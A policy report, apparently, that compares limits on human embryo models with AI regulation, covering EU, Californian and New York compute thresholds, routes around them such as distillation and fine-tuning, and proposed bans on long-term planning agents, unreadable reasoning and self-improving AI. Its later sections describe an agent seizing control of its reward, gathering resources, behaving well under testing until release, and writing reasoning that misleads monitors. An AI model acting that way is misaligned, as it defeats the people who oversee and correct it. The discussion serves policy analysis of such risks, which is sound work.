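In a normal embryo the primitive streak always appears before the nervous system, so a scientist who stops at the streak knows that no nervous system has formed. Aach and colleagues argued that this inference fails for embryo models. A scientist might turn stem cells into the cells of the three germ layers separately, then use a 3D printer to arrange them as a flat disc, with signalling cells at the right points. The disc would resemble an embryo after gastrulation without having gone through gastrulation or formed a streak. It could then develop neural tissue, which might one day be able to feel pain. A rule requiring the scientist to stop when the streak appears would never take effect.

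Moving the limit to a later stage would not solve the problem, because a scientist could bypass that stage too. Aach and colleagues compare the existing rule to a stop sign on a highway, which does nothing about drivers who go off-road. They propose a fence around the territory itself, with the limit set at the first appearance of the nerve structures needed for pain, however the model came to have them. In this report's terms, they wanted to replace a proxy rule with a capability rule. A compute threshold for AI has the same weakness as the existing embryo rule, because better training methods need less compute.

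They also rejected lists of forbidden procedures. Earlier guidelines could rely on such lists because only a few types of cell could start an embryo, and only a few things could be done with them. Tissue engineering allows too many combinations of cells, signals and printing methods for anyone to list.

The streakless disc is only a partial counterexample, because the 14-day rule also counts days. If the disc counted as an embryo, the scientist would still have to destroy it by the end of day 14. But a day count works only if development starts at the beginning and runs at a normal speed. Aach and colleagues mention a method that turns stem cells into neurons in four days. In *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026) reject a limit based only on time because models can skip stages and do not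 develop at a predictable pace.

Aach's group had already met the problem in its own laboratory. In 2011 the researchers removed the living cells from mouse embryos and injected human stem cells into the remaining scaffold, hoping it would guide the human cells to form many tissues at once. They realised that these tissues might include a primitive heart supplying a primitive brain. Their university's oversight committee found that the work violated none of the guidelines. The researchers ended the experiments largely because they could not get nutrients into the tissue.

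Their history of the 14-day rule emphasizes pain more than the Warnock report did, but their argument does not depend on this. They point out that engineers may be able to split or merge embryo models by printing and patterning them, so the end of natural twinning might not mark the start of an individual either.

### Objections to a limit at the feature

Nobody knows how to detect the feature that matters most, the capacity to feel pain. Moris and colleagues describe the range of opinion about an ordinary fetus. Many scientists think pain requires a connection through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex, which probably exists at 22 to 24 weeks. Others point to the first nerve projections from the thalamus, at 12 to 18 weeks. Basic sensitivity to touch is present at about eight weeks. The answer also depends on whether "pain" means a conscious experience or a physical response. Scientists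 disagree this much about a fetus, whose anatomy they know, so they will find it even harder to judge an embryo model that has only some of the parts.

A limit set at a feature such as the ability to feel pain also leaves no margin for error, because by the time a scientist found that an embryo model could feel pain, the harm the rule was meant to prevent might already have happened. The limit at the primitive streak avoided this problem because the streak appears long before an embryo could feel pain.

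Aach and colleagues suggested basing the safety margin on missing parts instead of days of development. For instance, a rule could require that at least two types of neuron in the pathway between the pain sensors and the cortex be absent or inactive, so that the pathway would still be broken if one type appeared unexpectedly. They offered this only as an illustration and acknowledged that an embryo model might feel pain without the complete normal pathway.

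*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) holds as a fixed principle that no model should ever be able to feel, and it returns to stages of development to set a margin before that point. The first tier of research would end when the neural tube closed, or when the model had both limb buds and a set number of somites (blocks of tissue), which corresponds to about day 28. Research under stricter oversight could continue to the equivalent of day 56.

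Using more than one marker makes the limit harder to bypass, because a model that never formed a neural tube might still grow limb buds and somites. But an isolated piece of brain tissue might have none of these, and then only the general principle would apply. The markers are still needed because nobody can measure compliance with the principle directly.

### Comparisons that the law forbids

Many proposals would treat a model as an embryo once the two were equivalent. To show that a model at the primitive-streak stage is equivalent to an embryo, scientists would have to compare it with real embryos at and beyond that stage, which the 14-day rule prevents them from growing. Aach and colleagues describe this circularity and credit earlier commentators with noticing it. Scientists could make the 2026 comparison of blastoids because they may study real blastocysts. For the third week of development,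 they have to rely heavily on monkey embryos, which implant differently from human embryos and develop on a different timetable.

A longer limit for real embryos would ease this difficulty, and several of those commentators suggested revisiting the rule partly for that reason. But a longer limit would not help prove what a model could become, because the conclusive test is implantation, which is as unacceptable for models as it is for cloned embryos.

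Regulators therefore have to infer potential from what they can observe. Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond integration*, find that advisory reports focus on which cell types a model contains, how they are organised and how they interact. But even in ordinary embryos, scientists do not fully understand which of these features predict further development. A test for potential is written as a capability rule, but in practice regulators have to apply it through proxies whose accuracy nobody can check.

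A more accurate embryo model is more useful to scientists, but it is also more likely to face the restrictions they hoped to avoid. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that calling something a model does not by itself lower its moral status if it shares the morally relevant features of an embryo. The argument leaves open which features those are, and a model could closely match an embryo's gene activity yet be unable to develop for more than a few days.

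Another option is to stop measuring equivalence. An earlier proposal by Rivron, Pera and colleagues, summarised in The Niche's *When does a human embryo model become the real thing* (2021), would have made the intention of the research the main ethical criterion. A regulator can assess intention from a research plan, without growing forbidden embryos for comparison. But a model may develop further than the scientist planned, so someone would have to monitor the result as well as the intention.

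### Australia treated iBlastoids as embryos

Australia was the one country where existing law clearly covered the new models. The Monash team contacted the national regulator, a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), in June 2020 and paused its work in July. The regulator decided that iBlastoids met the legal definition of a human embryo (NHMRC, 2023). The team therefore needed a licence and could not grow iBlastoids for more than 14 days.

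Under NHMRC guidance, which Luijkx and colleagues reproduce, a model can meet Australia's primitive-streak test without forming a streak or passing through gastrulation. This answers part of Aach's objection, because the streak serves as a measure of how far the model could develop.

The guidance also requires an "intact conceptus", with the potential to form the supporting tissues as well as the body, so NHMRC decided that Moris's three-dimensional gastruloid was not an embryo. Aach's printed disc would probably not qualify either if it lacked those tissues, even if it grew a working nervous system. The Australian test therefore covers the models that most resemble embryos, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to feel pain.

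The regulator licensed the Monash work in October 2022. NHMRC's *Licence 309729 version 5* (2024) allowed the team to look for other ways of making iBlastoids and to derive stem cells from them. It describes the structures as "human embryos (and human embryo clones)", presumably because each carries the genes of the person who donated the skin cells.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics overstated the legal restriction when it said in June 2026 that Australia's interpretation had "effectively halted" research on embryo models there. The regulator did issue a licence, and gastruloids of the Moris type do not need one. But the Monash team waited 27 months for permission to resume work it had begun without a licence, while laboratories in Britain needed no such permission. The delay may have discouraged other Australian teams from applying, though one case is not enough to show that it did.

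### Britain and the Netherlands left a gap

In Britain, lawyers and regulators generally do not regard current embryo models as embryos. The 2008 definition of an embryo is circular, so it does little to settle whether a structure that never involved an egg counts as one. Cave describes this as a regulatory gap, because embryo law does not apply and Parliament has not written separate rules. Other laws govern where the stem cells come from, but not what a scientist may grow from them.

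The university research network Cambridge Reproduction and the charity Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code in 2024 to fill the gap. It covers every type of human embryo model and calls for oversight in proportion to a model's complexity. If scientists ever judged that a model could very likely develop fully in a womb, the model would be "viewed as an 'embryo', and would be governed as such", according to a passage of the code that Luijkx and colleagues quote.

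The Nuffield Council disagrees with that last step. It wants the law to keep models and embryos separate even if scientists can no longer tell them apart by their capacity to develop. This amounts to defining an embryo by its origin, which is how the 1990 Act ran into trouble with cloning. Unlike the Act, the Council's proposal would still regulate models excluded from embryo law, through separate rules that include a ban on implanting them and a maximum equivalent to 56 days of development.

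Cave reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing models, which imitate an embryo, from replicas, which reproduce one closely. She argues that even a replica need not always come under embryo law. A critic who values embryos for their potential could fairly ask why two entities with the same potential should be protected differently. The Council's answer is partly practical. It thinks embryo law would be disproportionate for models and would not address the concerns particular to them.

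Dutch law also uses a test of potential but excludes current embryo models. The test requires the capacity to grow into a human being, not just to reach the primitive-streak stage, and nobody has yet shown that even an animal embryo model can develop fully.

In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised the government to treat "intact" models as "non-conventional embryos" and to allow research on them up to the equivalent of 28 days. It described intact models by the cell types they contain and by how closely they look and behave like ordinary embryos, features an inspector could observe. The advice complicates an earlier Dutch policy, a €14 million programme on embryo models that the government launched to make embryo research as redundant as possible (Dondorp 2021, *The closer the knit the tighter*). If the best models are legally embryos, that programme could replace one kind of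 embryo research with another.

### From categories to case-by-case review

The ISSCR first tried to sort embryo models by the tissues they contained. Its 2021 guidelines called a model "integrated" if it had both embryonic and supporting tissues, and required stricter review for these models because they might be able to keep developing. Blastoids were integrated and gastruloids were not. The distinction was easy to apply, but BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* records the objection that some non-integrated models had developed complex structures. The presence of supporting tissues turned out to be a poor proxy for the features that concerned people.

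In 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction and extended review to nearly all three-dimensional models, in proportion to their complexity. According to Moris and colleagues, only the simplest models were exempt, such as flat patterned colonies and organoids, which imitate a single organ. The exemption covers the kind of flat colony in which Warmflash grew a primitive streak. This is sensible if the streak matters only as a sign of later development, because a flat colony will not develop a brain.

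In 2023, Rivron and colleagues proposed a new definition of an embryo as a group of human cells that, together with "elements fulfilling extra-embryonic and uterine functions", has the potential to form a fetus (reported in Scimex's *Is it time to rethink how we define a human embryo?*). They expected that improved embryo models might eventually pass a tipping point and become embryos in law. They proposed looking for that point indirectly, by checking how closely human models follow normal development and whether the equivalent animal models can grow into live animals.

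Animal tests avoid transferring a human model, which is forbidden, but species differ, so a live mouse would be only indirect evidence about people. Another problem is that the wording would exclude every model made so far, as BioNews' *New legal definition of embryo proposed* notes. Read literally, it might also exclude an ordinary IVF embryo in a dish, where nothing performs the functions of a womb.

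In April 2026, Moris and colleagues, including Rivron, took a different approach, asking review committees to consider a model's stage of development, how far its organs work together, its potential to reach the fetal stage and its capacity to form neural circuits. They should also consider features that trouble the public, such as a beating heart or a face, even if these have no moral importance in themselves. None of these features is a cut-off. Scientists would propose an end point for each project, explain how they would detect it, and need a new review to go further.

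The framework closes one loophole in tests of a model's potential. If a model lacks a placenta but the scientist plans to supply a device that does the same job, the committee should treat the model as strictly as one with its own placenta. Moris and colleagues are also wary of technical fixes such as genetic "kill switches" or growing a model in anaesthetic, because suppressing an ability may raise different ethical questions from never creating it.

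The framework has no bright line, so two committees could reach different decisions about the same model, and a member of the public could not check either decision by counting days. Moris and colleagues recommend that committees share their criteria and expertise internationally, which would reduce inconsistency but not remove it.

The table compares how each approach treats a human blastoid and a neural structure like Aach's that has neither a primitive streak nor supporting tissues.

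| Law or proposal | Blastoid | Neural structure | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian law | Embryo if it meets the potential test, as iBlastoids do | Probably not an embryo | 14 days for embryos |
| British law | Generally not an embryo | Generally not an embryo | None for models |
| British voluntary code, 2024 | Needs review | Needs review | Case by case |
| Dutch law | Not an embryo at present | Not an embryo | None for models |
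| Dutch Health Council, 2023 | Embryo if intact | Not an embryo | Equivalent of 28 days if intact |
| ISSCR, 2025 | Needs review | Needs review unless it is simple enough to be exempt | No set number of days |
| Moris and colleagues, 2026 | Needs review | Needs review, with precautions against sentience | An end point for each project |

Definitions that require a complete embryo do not cover the neural structure. Case-by-case review covers both, but the ISSCR guidelines and the British code carry no criminal penalties. Researchers, journals and funders may still enforce them, as they did with the 14-day limit in the United States.

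The gap in British law lets laboratories develop models without waiting for a licence, but it also extends to implanting them, which almost nobody defends. The "permitted embryo" rule does not cover models, so in June 2026 the Nuffield Council was still asking the government to make implanting them illegal. In Australia, the decision that delayed the Monash team also brought iBlastoids under the existing ban on implanting a human clone.

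## Which AI rules already count inputs or name techniques, and how have they aged?

The European Union first planned to define AI much as Japan had defined cloning, with a list of methods. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act covering software that developers had built with any technique in its Annex I. The list had three entries:

- machine learning, "including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning"
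- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which reason from facts and rules that people have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The definition, which Schuett quotes, also required the software to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, but most useful software does that.

Annex I was too broad, unlike South Australia's definition of cloning, which was too narrow. Read literally, the annex's last entry covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures and a satnav that searches for the shortest route. Many of the Act's duties applied only to high-risk uses, so the satnav's maker would have had few obligations. But a bank that scored loan applicants with a decades-old statistical formula would have been running a regulated AI system.

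The European Commission intended to update the list as technology changed. National governments worried more about breadth, and by July 2022 several were calling a revised definition "too broad and ambiguous", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2022). The Council, where those governments negotiate, deleted Annex I from its version of the bill that November. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) says the aim was to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". The Council kept machine learning and the logic-based methods but moved their descriptions into recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help interpret an EU law.

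The final Act leaves techniques out of the definition and covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. In the European Commission's *Recital 12*, the key characteristic is a "capability to infer", and machine learning appears only as one way of achieving it. The EU had replaced a mechanism definition with something close to a capability definition, which is more flexible but harder to apply. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warns against applying the definition "mechanically". *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, objects that the guidelines exclude some systems that use machine learning, on the grounds that a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The trend-line spreadsheet is probably outside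 the law now, but a company with slightly more sophisticated software has to guess whether the law covers it.

Annex I is weak evidence of how quickly a list of techniques goes out of date. The EU dropped it for being too broad before it became law, and its first entry, machine learning, still describes the leading systems of 2026.

### Compute thresholds in law

For the most powerful models, the Act combines a capability rule with a proxy for capability. A general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

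The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It can contest the classification with evidence of what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute but has equivalent capabilities.

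Britain's 1990 embryo law also relied on a presumption, in its case about when the primitive streak appears. Unlike AI developers under the EU's rules, scientists could not rebut it.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) added a lower threshold to identify general-purpose models. A model normally counts as one if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer has lighter duties, including having a copyright policy. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

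The guidelines give developers two ways to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by their effective speed and running time, or they can work from the model's architecture. For a standard language model, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the approximation 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

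DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Yet *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes it as state of the art at its release among open models, which anyone can download.

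A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. California then used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" to train. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish information about each new one and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

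New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on that model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

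### Caps in draft treaties

Crossing any of these legal thresholds only adds duties. Some draft international agreements would instead forbid training above a set amount of compute, as the 14-day rule forbids growing an embryo past a set day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four specify a cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, above 10^27.

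| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher draft | Monitoring |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Duties of a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 | Scher draft | Prohibition |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^25 | Miotti and Aguirre drafts | Licensing |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah draft | Prohibition |
| 10^26 | California and New York | Transparency and incident reporting |
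| 10^27 | Miotti and Aguirre drafts | Prohibition |

The strictest cap is a thousandth of the loosest, partly because some of these proposals would forbid what developers already do and others would leave them room to scale up. Barnett estimates that frontier models in 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. A cap at 10^24 would have stopped developers from repeating their own work, a restriction the Warnock committee never had to ask embryologists to accept. A cap at 10^27 would have left the largest developers about a tenfold margin. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which would use up that margin in about 18 months, whereas embryologists took 26 years to reach day 13.

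### Why count compute?

A regulator can find out about a model's planned compute before the model exists, but nobody can evaluate its capabilities until it has been trained. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know beforehand that they will cross a threshold.

Computing on this scale is also hard to hide. Suppose a developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days. The building would draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching such images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, but missed all four below that size.

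Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments that wanted to track new chips would have to watch only a few sites.

Misreporting compute is easier than hiding a data centre. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing thresholds rely on developers' own figures, which no government has an independent technical way to verify. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Embryo inspectors also depend on a laboratory's records, but they can inspect the incubator directly.

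### How capability separates from training compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. A quarter needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. About half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of most language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017, roughly 250,000 times less than the EU threshold. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, so the true totals were higher, but researchers working under a cap would use less compute. A cap on training compute alone would therefore do little to slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

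Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else used. A stronger model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the answers. Under Recital 111, the EU counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data, but the wording apparently does not cover the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. Embryo models that start partway through development caused a similar problem for the 14-day rule.

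Instead of training a large model from scratch, developers can also fine-tune an existing one (train it further on a narrower set of examples), reuse some of its components, or enlarge it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists all three among known ways to stay below a threshold. California's law partly addresses this by adding the compute used for a developer's modifications to the original total. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train without being treated as the provider of a new model.

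A model can also perform better if it does more computation each time someone uses it, either by reasoning in more steps or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, so repeated attempts work better for code the user can run than for advice the user can't check.

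Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation, so the method's computing needs grow quickly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that if dangerous performance needs a lot of computation at the time of use, it may be possible only in large data centres that a treaty would already monitor. However, the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York count only the computation used in training.

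### What happens to 10^25 in three years?

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that takes C operations now will take C/k^t after t years. Barnett cites published estimates of k ranging from 3 to 60. The table applies both ends of that range to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixtyfold fall each year |
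|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

At the lower rate, a developer with 100 H100 chips could train the model in about three and a half months by the third year. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container without cooling equipment that would reveal them. At the higher rate, a single chip could do it in about 32 hours, if the model fitted in its memory. A treaty cap of 10^24 would stop blocking this capability after about two years at the lower rate and seven months at the higher.

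The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) derived the threefold figure from how well models predict text, which mostly captures improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. Scher (2025) derived the sixtyfold figure from how much less compute later models needed to match the test scores of earlier ones. Those scores can also reflect fine-tuning, better data and distillation from the leading models. The sixtyfold figure may therefore already include several of the other ways capability can improve without a matching increase in compute, so adding them separately could count them twice.

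The broader measure is closer to what a regulator needs, because an ability is equally dangerous whether it came from a better algorithm or from distillation. It is also less reliable, since developers may train their models for particular tests, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. Neither estimate measured a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and nobody knows whether either rate will last three years.

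### Should the number go up or down?

Most of the political pressure in Europe has been to raise the EU threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The following spring, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) described the number as a relic of 2023 technology and said tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission, which can change theVALUE without a new Act, listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, days before the rules became enforceable.

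Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can now produce what once took 10^25 FLOP. This conflicts with the case for raising it only if the threshold has a single purpose. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold meant to identify those models has to rise as they improve. A treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, however, has to lower its cap as that ability takes less compute to produce. If a legislature sets a threshold without stating its purpose, it will have no way to decide whether to raise or lower it.

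The 14-day rule never had this problem for ordinary embryos, so Parliament could keep the number without changing what the rule allowed. People who want a limit of 28 or 30 days argue that scientists should be free to study later stages, not that embryos now develop at a different speed.

### Thresholds as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to select which models to examine, not measure their danger. Ansari accepts thresholds as a "pre-screen" for this reason but rejects them as a complete system of regulation. A mistaken filter also does less harm than a mistaken prohibition. If a harmless model crosses the EU threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps argue its case to the Commission.

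This is a good defence of the EU's rule, which lets a developer rebut the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. It is a weaker defence of the California and New York rules, whose definitions exclude any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. It does not support the treaty caps, because under a cap nobody examines the model before the prohibition applies.

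Even the EU's filter depends on having few models to examine. Officials can designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP only if they know about it, and they will find more models the lower they have to look. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. That is close to the level at which Epoch AI had already counted 201 models.

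## Should particular AI architectures or training methods be banned?

A compute threshold applies to any system trained with enough computation, whatever the method. Some researchers and legislators would instead restrict particular methods. They worry about agents that pursue long-term goals, models whose reasoning nobody can read, AI that improves AI, research that would make compute caps ineffective, and machines that might suffer.

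### Agents that plan over long periods

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made the most prominent proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They write that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and they want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

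The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent that learns through reinforcement learning to collect distant rewards, but the definition covers any method with the same purpose.

Michael Cohen explained the danger in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He assumes an agent that understands the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally under uncertainty. Such an agent could not rule out that seizing control of its own reward signal would bring the highest reward, and it could easily test the idea. If it then found a way to take control from the people who administer the reward, doing so would earn it more reward than obeying them. It would also have a reason to keep acquiring resources, to further reduce the chance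 of anyone interrupting the reward. Cohen had put this more simply to British MPs, telling them that if you go into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats, the bear will probably take the treats by force (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

Cohen wants a rule about design because he doubts that testing would reveal this danger. An agent that could recognise a test would have a reason to behave well until its developer released it, so years of good results from less capable agents would prove little about how it would behave after release.

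The argument depends on whether training with rewards produces a system that pursues reward for its own sake. Cohen grants that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. A trained model might likewise develop goals other than reward. He replies that the agents that perform best in a complicated world will probably be those that stay open-minded about where reward comes from and act on what they learn. This is a good reason to be cautious about very capable agents, but it doesn't establish what they would want.

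The words "sufficiently capable" add a capability condition to the ban. Cohen would list abilities that suggest an agent could escape human control, then estimate the computing power and training needed to produce them. He would exempt systems that only imitate people because, he argues, a better imitation only resembles a person more closely. He admits that the ban would also stop some harmless agents, because nobody can yet tell which planning agents would not escape if they had the chance.

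A developer could also build an equivalent system by distillation, collecting plans from an agent built in a country without the ban and training a second model to reproduce them. The second model might plan almost as well, but a law that named reinforcement learning would not cover it because it was not trained that way. Cohen's wording might cover it, but the developer could argue that the model was designed to imitate. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which avoids this dispute because it does not depend on how the agent was trained.

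### Models whose reasoning people cannot read

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that someone who monitors this text can step in if it expresses a worrying intention. Other designs have models reason in "latent space", using lists of numbers that never become words. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that these designs limit what people can see even if nothing in training pushes a model to hide its reasoning. IAPS, the think tank that published the report by Delaney and colleagues, expects competition to favour more efficient architectures, so developers may adopt these designs anyway.

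None of the main proposals calls for a ban. Delaney and colleagues offer a framework for deciding when developers need to coordinate to keep models' reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of how well people can monitor their models and, other things being equal, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to publish a few indicators regularly so that independent evaluators can follow the trend. The indicators cover how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing, and how much it helps monitors detect problems. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed the full set.

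A ban on latent reasoning would regulate purely by mechanism, and it would be hard to define. Every neural network, including those that write out their reasoning, does some of its work in numbers that nobody can read. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide how much unreadable reasoning to allow. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible, and a simple ban might forbid those too.

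The law would also have to specify who must be able to read the reasoning. Ansari reports that Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI provides only summaries.

Ansari cites evidence that models sometimes write reasoning that does not faithfully represent their computation. A model could therefore comply with a ban on latent reasoning and still leave its monitors badly informed. Requiring that monitors be able to detect misbehaviour would serve the ban's purpose more directly, but regulators would need a reliable test of that ability. Until one exists, disclosure is the better policy, because it produces the evidence a later rule would need without locking in current architectures.

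### AI that improves AI

American legislators have concentrated on self-improvement. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rather than on what AI executives wanted.

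California followed on 7 December. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit the share of computing power the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement. The bill would target the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

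A bipartisan federal bill would only measure how automated AI development is becoming. Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains that federal evaluators could ask developers how much AI development happens without human review, and would test whether new models can do AI research on their own. Whitesides warns that small glitches can "snowball" when machines train machines. His bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a ban.

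Barnett, a MIRI researcher, argues in *The Closing Window* that a model that is harmless in itself could help build a dangerous successor, and that developers have a strong incentive to create such a model because its danger is less obvious.

A company could most easily get around a ban on self-improving models by having its models propose every change and an employee approve each one. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, raised this problem at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing, where he warned against definitions of AI that a company could escape by adding "a human dummy rubber-stamping decisions". It is also unclear whether a model that designs a different, better model has improved itself. The Whitesides bill avoids that question by referring to work on "subsequent AI models".

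A broad ban on using AI to improve AI would cover work that developers do every day, such as asking a model to speed up training code. To exempt this work, legislators would have to say how much human direction makes it acceptable, and a company's records may not show how much there was.

The California cap allows some of this work, but because it limits only the share of computing power used, the amount allowed grows as a company adds chips. Under a hypothetical 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for self-improvement. If it doubled its chips, it could use 20,000. The quarterly adjustments could correct for this if officials could tell which computing jobs counted as self-improvement.

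Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence, according to MeriTalk. Its central ban therefore depends on what a system can do, not on whether AI helped to build it.

### Research bans in draft agreements

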